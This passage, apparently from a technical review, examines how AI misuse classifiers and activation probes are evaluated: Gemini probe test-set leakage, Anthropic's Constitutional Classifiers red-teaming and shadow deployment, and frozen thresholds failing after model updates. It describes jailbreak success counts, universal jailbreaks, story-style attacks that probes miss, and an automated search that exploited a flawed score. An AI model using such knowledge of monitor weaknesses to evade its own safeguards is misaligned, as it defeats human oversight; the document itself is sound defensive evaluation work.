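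Even the ordinary short prompts differ between validation and test, since none of the validation prompts involve coding and all of the test prompts do. Kramár and colleagues did this to avoid tuning the threshold on the distribution they tested on. It makes the test harder, because ordinary programming looks more like hacking than most other requests do.

No prompt appears in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. The researchers also looked for shared requests inside longer prompts, and excluded 1,711 of 2,147 long attack prompts because they contained a request that matched the training data. A search for identical prompts would have missed these matches because the surrounding code was different.

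The nine test results are not independent. The researchers made the jailbreaks and stories from the short attack requests in the test set, so an unusual selection of requests would affect all three miss rates. The seven kinds described as absent from validation may not all have been absent, because an appendix lists validation prompts for five of them, including 4,277 jailbreaks. If the researchers used these prompts to set the thresholds, the test was less strict than the main description suggests.

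### One threshold from a weighted sum

For each probe, the researchers chose the threshold τ that minimised

L(τ) = Σ wᵢeᵢ(τ) / Σ wᵢ

on the validation data, where eᵢ is the error rate on one kind of input and wᵢ is its weight. The weight is 50 for flagging ordinary prompts, 2 for flagging benign security questions, and 5 for missing attacks. They then reported the same sum over all nine kinds in the test data.

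The validation data contains only ordinary prompts and attacks, so the weighted error depends on two rates. A threshold that flags 0.2% of ordinary prompts and misses 12% of attacks has a weighted error of (50 × 0.2 + 5 × 12)/55, or 1.27%. A lower threshold that flags 0.8% and misses 8% has an error of 1.45%, so under the rule, the higher threshold is better. Flagging one more ordinary prompt in a hundred adds as much to the error as missing ten more attacks in a hundred.

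The published test totals match a weight of 2 on missed attacks instead of the 5 in this rule. With the stated weights, the selected probe's error would be about 4.2% and Flash's about 3.1%. Flash has the lower error either way, but the discrepancy shows why a developer should report the separate error rates as well as the total.

### Error bars and the cascade

In Kramár and colleagues' results table, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro both have lower weighted errors than any probe, so the table doesn't support their claim that a variant of the selected probe outperforms all the language models. The probes do offer similar accuracy at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

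The researchers draw 95% intervals for both types of detector. The probes' intervals show how much the result would vary with another 100 random training runs, while Flash's interval shows how much it would vary with another sample of test prompts. Flash's formula, applied to both with sample sizes inferred from the reported percentages, gives margins of about 0.35 percentage points for Flash and 0.4 for the selected probe. Much of this uncertainty comes from the long benign prompts, which have a large weight although there are only 812 of them, of which the selected probe flagged ten.

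The evidence that the new designs improve on older probes is stronger. When the researchers resampled their training runs, the selected probe beat the plain attention probe more than 99.6% of the time. It beat the best design from an automated search only 51% of the time, which is little evidence that either of those two is better.

A false-positive rate of 0.7% is still high for a detector that blocks requests by itself. If one prompt in a thousand were a short attack request and the rest were ordinary coding prompts, only about one in nine flagged prompts would be an attack. The researchers therefore tested a cascade that uses the probe's result when the score is clearly high or low and sends cases with intermediate scores to Flash. Sending about 8% of cases to Flash gave a lower error than using either detector alone, though an appendix gives the share for the same cascade as about 3%.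 Most of the error bars on the cascade's cost curve overlap, so its advantage over Flash is uncertain.

### Choices that may have used test data

Kramár and colleagues made some of their choices without the test set, but not all of them:

| Choice | Data used |
|---|---|
| Threshold for each probe | Validation |
| Best of 100 seeds | Validation |
| Architecture found by automated search | Validation, plus some long prompts otherwise kept for testing |
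| Probe used in later experiments | Test results |
| Cascade thresholds | Validation in one passage, test in another |
| Weight on missed attacks | Not stated |

A seed determines the random numbers used in training, including a network's starting weights. Kramár and colleagues write that trying many seeds can find probes that "fit both the validation and test set better". They kept the seed with the lowest validation error and then reported its test error, so they did not use the test set to choose the seed.

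Choosing seeds on test data would have lowered the measured error much more than choosing them on validation data did. Across ten architectures, Kramár and colleagues found that choosing the seed with the lowest validation error reduced test error by an average of 0.8 points, compared with the seed with the median validation error. Choosing the seed with the lowest test error would have reduced it by 2.1 points. For the plain attention probe, this would have given an error of 1.8% instead of 3.5%, which is lower than Flash's.

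In the Delft experiment, such gaps were due to luck, because the validation and test data came from the same pool. Here, some seeds may truly handle long prompts better, and validation data without long prompts can't show which ones. Rescoring the best test seeds on new prompts of the same nine kinds would show how much of their lead was real.

The automated search is harder to judge. It used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly edits programs and builds on those that score well. Starting from an attention probe, it tried about 2,500 architectures. Their scores included errors on some long prompts, whereas the selected probe was run on long prompts only in the test. Kramár and colleagues don't say whether any of the prompts used in the search were also in the test set. Even if none were, the design had already been chosen partly for its performance on long prompts. The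 final architecture, retrained on short prompts, missed 4.8% of attacks in long code, so the search may have found a real improvement. But this result is weaker evidence that the design would work on unfamiliar kinds of input.

The researchers note, as some reassurance, that the architecture also did well on other datasets with a different model. But the plain attention probe did equally well there, so those datasets don't test the architecture's advantage on long prompts.

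They also noticed that the search had partly selected lucky seeds and that test results improved less than validation scores suggested, so they averaged over several seeds. *AIRA_2* attributes a similar gap in research agents partly to using one validation set both to guide the search and to choose the final entry. A poorly designed score can cause worse problems. When Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to write jailbreaks, the scoring program counted a missing reply as a success, so AlphaEvolve produced prompts long enough to crash the servers.

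The researchers acknowledge that they plotted the cascade's test results for a range of thresholds, but they consider this harmless because they varied only one parameter. The bias is probably small, but the point with the lowest error on such a curve will still look slightly better than it is.

The change in weights may matter more. Kramár and colleagues first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 after seeing very high miss rates, which lowered the thresholds. The selected probe's misses on story attacks fell from 69.6% to 42.5%, while its false positives on ordinary prompts rose from 0.2% to 0.7%. The change also reversed one of the main comparisons. The probe had beaten Flash by 0.88% to 1.32% under the old weights, but Flash did better under the new ones. The researchers report both sets of results but don't say which data prompted the change. If it was the test data,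 then the test data helped set every threshold in the main results.

### How well thresholds transfer

Other studies suggest that a threshold can keep its intended false-positive rate on similar data and lose it elsewhere. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained a probe on long sessions in which AI agents use tools. They set thresholds that flagged at most 5% of benign validation sessions, then left them unchanged:

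| Benign test data | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Sessions from the same sources | 5.44% |
| Ordinary coding sessions | 0.56% |
| Single security requests that sound alarming | 5.73% |

The last figure is worse than it looks because the 5% target applied to whole sessions, in which any one of many passages could trigger an alert. A single request should trigger one much less often. The detection rate also fell, from 93.1% of harmful passages in the original kind of session to 78.7% of single harmful requests.

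Fomin found even wider variation by leaving each dataset out of training in turn. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, probes flagged 0.4% of one set of benign questions and instructions, but 17.4% of ordinary business emails. The probes in *False Sense of Security* (2025) were more than 98% accurate on familiar data, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 points when the data changed.

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, raised the probes' AUROC on unseen datasets by up to about four points by adding a short instruction that asks the monitored model to classify each input. They describe this as a gain in ranking, not calibration, so a developer would still have to check the threshold on each new kind of input.

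### Splitting by kind or by date

None of the splits in the Gemini study is dated. Its results show how the probes handle changes that the designers anticipated, such as longer prompts and story-like attacks, but not how they handle unanticipated ones. The nine kinds don't include sessions in which an agent uses tools, for example, though Alfano and colleagues used such sessions for their main evaluation later that year.

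A later test period can include such surprises, but only those that occur before it ends. A period ending in September 2026 would have missed the rise in cyberattacks that Alfano and colleagues date to October. A test period may also contain too few examples of a rare attack to reveal a serious weakness. If 2% of the attacks in a test month are hidden in long code, a probe that misses 88% of these loses less than two percentage points of overall detection, which a developer could easily mistake for noise. Testing the probe separately on attacks hidden in long code makes the weakness obvious.

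However, testing each kind of prompt separately doesn't show how often each kind occurs. The selected probe misses 2.4% of known jailbreaks and 42.5% of story attacks, so its overall miss rate depends heavily on how common each kind of attack is. The weights in the error formula reflect how much the researchers care about each mistake, not how common it is. Researchers can estimate these frequencies from dated traffic if the sample is representative and reviewers also look for attacks among the prompts that the probe passed.

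A developer can combine the two approaches by setting the threshold on May's prompts, then reporting June's overall rates and a separate rate for each kind of input. For kinds that are rare in June, the developer can add a fixed number of newly written prompts and leave them out of the overall rates. If a new kind of attack appears in June, the developer can add it to the list of input kinds for July.

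## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers: thresholds, red-teaming and a month of live traffic

Anthropic has tested its Constitutional Classifiers on live traffic and paid people to attack them. The classifiers mainly block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In December 2025, a new version flagged 0.05% of queries in a month of real traffic. This is good evidence that the classifier would refuse few ordinary users, although the researchers don't say whether they fixed its threshold before the month began. The evidence on attacks is weaker, because red-teamers found only 1 to 13 serious vulnerabilities in each of four systems, too few to show which system is hardest to break.

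### Two systems in the 2025 paper

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained the original classifiers on synthetic data. They wrote a constitution listing permitted and forbidden kinds of content and had a language model generate examples of each. One classifier checked the user's prompt and another checked the reply as the model produced it.

The paper's two best-known results come from different systems. In one test, 183 active participants spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions. But the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. An improved system raised refusals by just 0.38 percentage points. Its constitution covered only chemical weapons, and the researchers tested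 it with automated attacks instead of people.

The researchers also trained improved classifiers on the prototype's constitution and replayed a tenth of the red-teamers' queries against them. The improved classifiers let fewer attacks through than the prototype did and refused about 1.74% of traffic. The researchers acknowledge, though, that the red-teamers had aimed their attacks at the prototype.

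Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for the improved system and kept the pair that caught the most attacks in their own jailbreak collection, subject to limits on refusals of benign prompts. For example, refusals could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on longer WildChat conversations and 5 percentage points on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful. The guarded system then blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the unguarded model.

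The collection included 5,681 attempts that used techniques absent from the training data. The researchers don't say whether they also excluded these attempts when choosing the thresholds. If they didn't, choosing two thresholds on so many attempts probably raised the measured detection rate by only a fraction of a percentage point. A bigger concern is that every attempt targeted one of the same ten questions. The paper also recommends building such collections for "hill climbing" (repeatedly improving a system against the same score), which would make them validation data.

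### Nineteen conversations

The 0.38-percentage-point rise in refusals comes from a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, so it amounts to 19 conversations. If the classifiers newly blocked exactly those 19, an exact 95% interval for the true rise is 0.23 to 0.59 percentage points (11.4 to 29.7 expected conversations per 5,000).

Anthropic's announcement of the 2025 paper nevertheless describes the rise as not statistically significant. Anthropic presumably compared the refusal rates with and without classifiers as if they came from separate samples, in which case the true rise could be zero. If both systems answered the same conversations, that method discards useful information. Classifiers can only add refusals, so they would have caused all 19 extra refusals, apart from random variation in the model's own replies.

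The sample is a useful check because the thresholds came from other datasets. But Sharma and colleagues don't give its dates or say whether they had scored earlier versions of the classifiers on the same conversations.

### Thresholds set on WildChat

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems in 2026. The first and oldest has separate classifiers for prompts and replies. The second, an exchange classifier, judges each reply together with its prompt. The third is a cascade, in which an exchange classifier that takes little compute sends suspicious exchanges to a better one. In the fourth, a probe on the guarded model's activations does the first check. The table shows the basis for each threshold and the share of live traffic that the system refused.

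| System | Basis for the threshold | Refused on live traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 0.1% refusals on WildChat | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 0.1% refusals on WildChat | 0.038% |
| Cascade | Second stage: 0.1% flagged on WildChat. First stage: flags the "vast majority" of internal red-team examples | 0.036% |
| Final system | Not stated | 0.050% |

The three systems with a known WildChat target all refused a smaller share of live traffic than the target. This is good for users, but it means the thresholds were higher than needed to limit refusals to 0.1% of live traffic, and lower ones might have caught more attacks.

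Of the cascade's two thresholds, the one based on WildChat limits refusals and the one based on red-team examples limits missed attacks. The second stage checks only what the first stage flags, so if the first stage flags 99% of old attacks but 90% of new ones, the cascade will miss at least 10% of the new ones, however good the second stage is.

Cunningham and colleagues designed the final system using about 7,000 red-team exchanges from participants whose work was never used for training. Separating the data by participant is sensible because one person's attacks are often variations on the same idea. However, they compared many probe designs on these exchanges and chose the weights for combining a probe with another classifier "on the test set".

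This probably did little harm. Weighting the probe and the small classifier equally worked almost as well as the best weights, and the final system uses 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. The best probe let through only about 1.4% of attacks. If it was the best of ten equally good designs with independent errors, its true rate would be about 1.6%.

### A month in shadow mode

In a shadow deployment, a new classifier scores live traffic without acting on it. The final system ran this way on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

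The month could therefore serve as a sealed test period, and it gives a much more precise estimate than 19 conversations. Cunningham and colleagues don't report the number of queries, but a million queries would produce about 500 flags and a 95% interval of roughly 0.046% to 0.055%.

Anthropic doesn't report how or when it set the final threshold. It may have done so in advance on WildChat, as it did for the other systems. That would be consistent with the 0.05% live rate, which lies between the live rates of the systems with a 0.1% WildChat target. But a shadow deployment also makes it easy to choose a threshold afterwards from the saved scores. If Anthropic chose the threshold to flag 0.05% of December's traffic, that figure is a setting rather than a test result. January's rate would probably be close to 0.05% unless the traffic changed, but someone would have to measure it.

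The published descriptions also differ. The 2026 paper reports a month of shadow deployment, but according to a figure caption in its appendix, the refusal rates for all four systems come from the first week after deployment. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a month of deployment and a refusal rate of 0.05% "on harmless queries", but the paper counts all flagged queries. Some of those may have been real attacks, so the share of harmless queries flagged is probably a little lower.

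Anthropic also reports an 87% drop by comparing the 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%, which measured something different. The 0.38% is a rise in refusals per conversation for a system that covered chemical weapons, while the 0.05% is the share of queries refused by a system that also covered other weapons. If the average conversation had five queries, a rise of 0.38% per conversation would be about 0.08% per query. A fairer comparison is with the 2026 paper's own version of the old design, which refused 0.073% of live traffic. By that measure the drop is about a third, and the final system refuses slightly more than the exchange classifier or the cascade.

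The shadow month provides no detection rate, because nobody labelled the 99.95% of queries that passed. It also can't show how people respond to a refusal, because ordinary users had no reason to reword their questions and attackers had no new defence to get around.

### Red-teaming rounds as one-time tests

Anthropic's evidence on detection comes largely from paid red-teamers. In the 2026 study, participants looked for a single method that would get answers to eight questions about weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to at least six of the questions and each of those answers scored at least half as well as an unguarded model's on a list of key details.

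A round of red-teaming can serve as a sealed test period if the developer freezes the classifier before the round starts. Each round can serve this purpose only once, because the developer then knows which attacks succeeded and will want to train on them. A large company can afford such a round. Anthropic paid participants $95,000 for attacking the prototype and $55,000 in a public challenge in February 2025.

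The public challenge was a one-time test, because Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout. It lasted a week, and 339 participants got past at least one of its eight questions. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days. Four people did so on the sixth and seventh days, one of them with a universal jailbreak, so a five-day test would have missed all four. Anthropic announced cash prizes on the third day, which may have increased effort.

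A round's result therefore depends on how long and how hard people try. Dividing vulnerabilities by queries partly corrects for this, but it doesn't give a miss rate, because a participant may send thousands of failed queries while developing one method that works. The table gives the counts from the 2026 paper, with exact 95% intervals that treat the discoveries as independent events.

| System | Guarded model | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | 95% interval |
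|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 10.0–32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1.1–32.0 |
| Cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 2.9–20.5 |
| Final system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.1–28.1 |

The final system's interval is wide because it rests on a single find. One find is consistent with an expected number anywhere from 0.025 to 5.57, which over 0.198 million queries works out to between 0.1 and 28.1 per million.

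### How far the differences hold up

Cunningham and colleagues describe the final system as the most robust of the four. Its vulnerability rate is about a quarter of the rate for separate classifiers, but the difference could be due to chance. The two rounds found 14 vulnerabilities, one of them in the final system, which received 22% of the combined queries. If both systems were equally easy to break, the final system would have one or none of the 14 about 15% of the time. An exact 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.006 to 1.8, so the final system could be easier to break.

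The same calculation gives 25% for the exchange classifier and 11% for the cascade. The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems combined, which had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were as easy to break as separate classifiers, a count that low would occur only about 4.5% of the time. This supports the idea that judging replies together with their prompts helps, although combining the systems after seeing the counts makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is.

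There is almost no evidence that the final system is more robust than the cascade. At the cascade's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, so finding one in the final system is unsurprising. A longer round would have given better evidence. At the final system's own rate, 695,000 queries would have produced three or four vulnerabilities, which would be fairly convincing evidence of improvement over the 13 for separate classifiers.

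Red-teamers found four universal jailbreaks against separate classifiers and none against the final system. At the earlier rate, 198,000 queries would produce an average of 1.1 universal jailbreaks, and would produce none about a third of the time. Bounty participants also found none against the cascade, but experts outside the program later did, using substantial effort and automated tools, so whether a universal jailbreak is found depends partly on who is looking.

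Cunningham and colleagues also note that the quickest discovery of a vulnerability in the final system took 30 hours, longer than the quickest in any other system. But red-teamers found only one vulnerability in that system, and the quickest of 13 discoveries will usually be faster than a single discovery, even if both systems are equally hard to break.

Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because skilled participants may find several related vulnerabilities. They also leave out differences between the rounds. Before testing the cascade and the final system, Anthropic:

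- replaced four of the eight questions, and gave participants the old ones along with their grading criteria;
- raised the top reward to $35,000, while paying less for methods that answered fewer questions;
- stopped charging queries against participants' credits.

It's hard to tell which way these changes moved the results. Sample questions and larger rewards should help attackers, but lower pay for partial success may have discouraged people from reporting methods that worked on only six questions. Participants may have sent more queries per success because queries were free, which would lower the vulnerability rate. The choice of questions could also matter a lot, since in the prototype test only four reports answered the hardest question, while more than 30 answered the easiest.

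The guarded model also changed. Cunningham and colleagues think this had little effect on their comparison of separate classifiers with the exchange classifier, because earlier work found that robustness depended mainly on the classifiers. That is plausible, but a more capable model might still give more detailed answers once someone gets past the classifier.

The query counts depend partly on the classifier. The researchers counted only participants who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people who were using the free access for other purposes. If a classifier refuses fewer queries, this rule will exclude more people, even if they are making genuine attempts.

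### What Anthropic does with the findings

Anthropic uses the findings from each red-teaming round to improve the next version. It developed the exchange classifier in response to two kinds of weakness found in tests of separate classifiers. Red-team examples also helped set the cascade's first threshold, and some participants' exchanges evidently went into training. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes patching weaknesses that government testers had found, and redesigning part of the safeguards after one discovery. These uses are sensible, but they keep the old attacks from being a neutral test of the new version.

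Anthropic therefore needs new rounds of testing. It continually tests deployed classifiers through its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, and sometimes runs separate rounds on versions it hasn't launched. Rounds before launch are more useful for deciding whether to release a classifier, while later rounds can reveal weaknesses that appear after launch.

In October 2026, Anthropic reported on an automated red-teaming system, which it had compared with human bounty rounds held between April 20 and September 11. The comparison used the same eight questions for three generations of its biological weapons classifiers, which removes one of the main problems with the earlier comparisons. However, Anthropic's developers could learn from the answers between generations, so adding a few new questions in each round would be a useful check.

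Updates can also loosen a classifier. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it deliberately blocked almost all biology requests and sent them to a less capable model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company then rewrote the constitution to allow more harmless uses and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model.

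Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still generally flag harmful requests, but it published no detection rate before or after the change. The 85% drop therefore measures only the change in how often harmless requests were blocked. Some of the drop may come from the classifier better distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, and some from a smaller safety margin. Anthropic could separate these effects by comparing the two versions' detection rates on the same new requests at equal false-positive rates.

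A low refusal rate also doesn't show that the classifier covers all the traffic it should. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the blocking classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026, a period that includes the shadow month. A deployment error also caused one apparent universal jailbreak of the 2025 prototype. Tests need to cover the whole system, including which requests reach the classifier and whether a flag stops the reply.

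In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), it has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5, while its cybersecurity classifiers produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch. The same safeguards may still have different error rates on a new model, since it may reply differently to the same prompts. If the safeguards include a probe like the one in the 2026 paper, the probe's input changes too.

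## Frozen thresholds when the model underneath is updated

Updating the model that a safety classifier monitors can change the classifier's error rates, even if the classifier and its threshold stay as they were in the test. Activation probes are especially vulnerable because their input is that model's internal activations. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim measured how 16 public model updates affected frozen probes. In the worst case, the share of benign prompts that a probe flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12% after the update, while its AUROC fell by only 0.0058.

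### The same probe on an updated model

For each update, the researchers trained a probe on 4,000 prompts, half of them harmful, using the old model's activations. They set the threshold so that at most 1% of a separate group of benign prompts reached it. Then they ran the same test prompts through the old and new models and scored both with the unchanged probe and threshold. To reduce the effect of chance, they averaged the results over 1,000 splits of the benign prompts into one group for setting the threshold and another for testing it.

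They tested two of the updates on a second dataset, which makes 18 comparisons. In the first phase, most of the updates turned a base model, which simply continues a text, into one that follows instructions. The false-positive rate at least doubled in 8 of 9 comparisons. The second phase mostly covered later versions and training stages of instruction-following models. There the rate at least doubled in 2 of 9 comparisons and at least halved in 1. The table shows seven of the 18:

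| Update | False-positive rate, new ÷ old | Detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First phase** | | | |
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base to instruct | 1.6 | 37.1% → 42.7% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
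| **Second phase** | | | |
| OLMo 2 7B, base to first training stage | 5.9 | 71.0% → 89.8% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Tülu 3 8B, second to final training stage | 0.9 | 82.8% → 81.4% | 0.987 → 0.987 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

(Each ratio is an average over the 1,000 divisions, which is why the first is higher than 15.12 divided by 1.01.)

Detection rose in all ten comparisons where false positives at least doubled, so those updates would mainly have hurt ordinary users. In the last row, the probe flagged almost no benign prompts but also missed nearly two-thirds of the harmful ones. A developer who tracked only complaints about refusals would have thought this update was an improvement.

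The two phases don't show that updates between instruction-following models are safer. In the first phase, the researchers gave every model the bare prompt, without the chat template, which is the formatting and standing text that normally surround a user's message. Few developers would deploy an instruction-following model this way, so 8 of 9 may overstate how often ordinary updates cause trouble. In the second phase, both updates that at least doubled the rate also changed the template or its default text, and the researchers couldn't separate the effect of those changes from the effect of the new weights. When they read the activations at the end of the template instead of averaging over the user's message, neither update doubled the rate, and one at least halved it. All the models had 9 billion parameters or fewer.

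Shire and Kim also fine-tuned one Mistral model themselves. At the worst-affected layer, the false-positive rate was 1.6 times its target after 25 training steps on general instructions, and 21 times its target after 25 steps on a safety dataset. They think safety training moved benign prompts towards what the probe classifies as harmful. They trained each version only once, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but an update meant to make a model safer clearly needs as much checking as any other. A short fine-tune can also have a large effect, since the error was largest after 25 steps and smaller after 100 and 400.

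### Why AUROC misses the change

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. In this invented example, the threshold is 6 and an update adds 3 to every score:

| Prompts | Old scores | New scores | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0, 1, 2, 3, 5 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Harmful | 4, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 7, 9, 10, 11, 12 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The harmful prompt scores higher in 24 of the 25 harmful-benign pairs both before and after the update, so the AUROC stays at 0.96. But the false-positive rate rises from zero to 40%, exactly as if the developer had lowered the threshold from 6 to 3.

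A modest shift in scores can greatly change the false-positive rate at a strict threshold. Suppose benign scores follow a bell curve and harmful scores follow the same curve two standard deviations higher. The AUROC is then 0.92, and a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate sits 2.33 standard deviations above the benign average. If an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations and the threshold stays the same, the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 15% and detection rises from 37% to 83%. These figures are close to the first row of the results above.

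The same shift would raise a 5% false-positive rate to about 37%. That is a smaller multiple, but it would affect many more users. In the Mistral comparison, a threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate flagged roughly a quarter of benign prompts, 5.2 times the intended rate.

Real updates also change how widely the scores spread. Shire and Kim therefore modelled each new score as

μ₁ + (old score − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀,

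where μ₀ and σ₀ are the average and standard deviation of the benign scores before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ are the same quantities afterwards. In the second phase, they applied the model to several layers of each network. In 22 cases the false-positive rate had changed by more than a factor of 1.5. The formula came within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 17 of them, while a shift without a change in spread did so in only 9. The formula uses scores from the new model, so it explains a change but can't predict one before the update.

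Model updates can also worsen a probe's ranking. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested frozen probes on two models and counted how often AUROC fell by at least 0.05. It did so in 43% to 54% of cases after fine-tuning, but in only 1% to 3% after quantisation, which stores a model's weights at lower precision. Shire and Kim don't know why their AUROC values changed so much less. A developer should check both AUROC and performance at the frozen threshold, since Duan's AUROC criteria would have flagged none of Shire and Kim's 18 comparisons.

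The more useful check, also simple, is to run stored benign prompts through the new model and count how many reach the threshold. Across 156 combinations of update and layer in the first phase, this check caught 94% of the cases where the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved, while Duan's AUROC criteria caught 2%. The benign-prompt check gave a false alarm in 11% of the other cases.

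### Resetting the threshold

If the false-positive rate has changed, the developer can set a new threshold from the same benign scores. Shire and Kim did this with 1,000 prompts in each first-phase comparison. With either stored or fresh prompts, the average rate returned to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target.

Resetting the threshold needs no new labels, but it requires the text of the benign prompts because their old scores can't be used to set the new model's threshold. These prompts must come from the same population as those used to set the original threshold. Live traffic is a poor substitute because it contains attacks. When the researchers adjusted the threshold to flag a constant share of all traffic, and harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5% of that traffic, the threshold became too high and detection fell to between 21% and 32%. They also found that tampering with the stored prompts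 or the update can weaken detection, so developers need to protect both.

Resetting the threshold may not restore the old detection rate. In the Mistral comparison, detection rose from 39.6% to 79.1% after the update, but fell to 35.1% when the threshold was reset to bring the false-positive rate back to 1%. In the other first-phase updates, detection after the reset was close to its old level or higher. Developers can tell whether detection has fallen only by scoring labelled harmful prompts.

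Nor will a single reset be as accurate as those averages suggest. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives an approximate rule for the number of benign samples needed:

n ≈ 4/(r²p),

where p is the target false-positive rate and r is the acceptable error as a fraction of it. A 1% rate needs about 6,400 samples to be accurate to within a quarter of the target, and a 0.1% rate needs 64,000. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), thresholds set for a 5% rate on only 100 benign prompts flagged between 4% and 9% of new ones.

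Berlin proposes rescaling the scores with every release so that a score of, say, 0.5 always corresponds to a 0.1% false-positive rate. Other systems can then keep the same threshold. In a test on card transactions, a target false-positive rate of 1% gave 1.02% on held-out data, and a target of 0.1% gave 0.10%. But the test used a single fraud detector and did not retrain it, so it supports the rescaling arithmetic more than the claim that the rates stay stable across releases.

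### Thresholds set on the wrong benign prompts

Berlin's method assumes that benign traffic changes slowly. That may be true within one service, but even when the model stays the same, false-positive rates can differ widely between collections of benign prompts, as they did for Fomin's probes.

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested five jailbreak detectors with four language models in *Beyond AUROC*. They set each threshold to flag 5% of prompts like those in Dolly, a collection of carefully written instructions. On real users' messages from WildChat, the false-positive rate exceeded 5% in 19 of the 20 detector-model combinations. One detector, MTK, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of benign ToxicChat messages, depending on the model. The researchers set each threshold using only 200 Dolly prompts, but sampling error alone would rarely produce a rate above about 9%. MTK also had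 fewer false positives when they set its threshold on equally small samples from ToxicChat, so the kind of prompt mattered more than the sample size.

Much of MTK's apparent detection came from a threshold that also flagged many benign messages. With Llama 2, the threshold set on Dolly caught an average of 96.5% of attacks across twelve families, but flagged 23.6% of benign ToxicChat messages. A threshold set on ToxicChat flagged only 5.4% of benign messages, but caught 57.0% of attacks. Lowering that threshold slightly would have raised detection of one attack family from 11% to 100%, while raising false positives from 5.4% to 7.6%. With Llama 3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 on the same family but caught only 0.2% of its attacks.

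Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, found a similar problem with seven models that judge images. They set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate on the training part of one benchmark. The average rate was 5.4% to 6.0% on that benchmark's test part, but 16.2% to 17.4% on a different benchmark. Calibrating the scores didn't help, as the rate on the second benchmark was then 17.4% or 19.5%, depending on the method. Some of the increase may reflect a different task, since the second benchmark asks about an image together with a question.

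Even a change of template can make a frozen threshold unreliable. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, studied a classifier that looks for instructions spreading between AI agents by measuring how much an email reply copies from earlier messages. Xiao chose a threshold that gave no alerts on 192 legitimate replies. On 192 replies to new kinds of request, with differently formatted source messages, the same procedure gave 15 false alerts (8%) for one language model and 69 (36%) for another. Half of the legitimate requests asked the agent to quote or reuse text, which the classifier penalises. The stricter threshold also reduced the number of spreading instructions caught from 11 of 19 to 1 of 19. No threshold would have worked well, because the scores for legitimate copying and for spreading instructions overlapped too much.

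### What to freeze with a test period

A test result describes a whole system, so the developer needs to record and fix more than the classifier's weights:

| Part | What to fix | What ends the result's validity |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Weights, instructions and any reference examples | Retraining, rewording or replacing the examples |
| Threshold | The number or the named mode | Any reset, including one that restores the false-positive rate |
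| Underlying model | Weights, settings, chat template and system prompt | An update, if the classifier reads activations or replies |
| Grader | Version, instructions and the code that counts errors | A new version, unless the developer regrades the old outputs |
| Policy | The written rules and categories of harm | A change in what counts as harmful, unless the developer relabels the prompts |

Small changes to a classifier can change its results substantially. When Weng and colleagues reworded their instructions in 15 ways without changing the task, the probability of harm for the same input had an average standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.30. MTK compares each prompt with a bank of reference examples. Tehabsim and colleagues redrew only that bank, and detection of one attack family on a Mistral model ranged from 0% to 100%.

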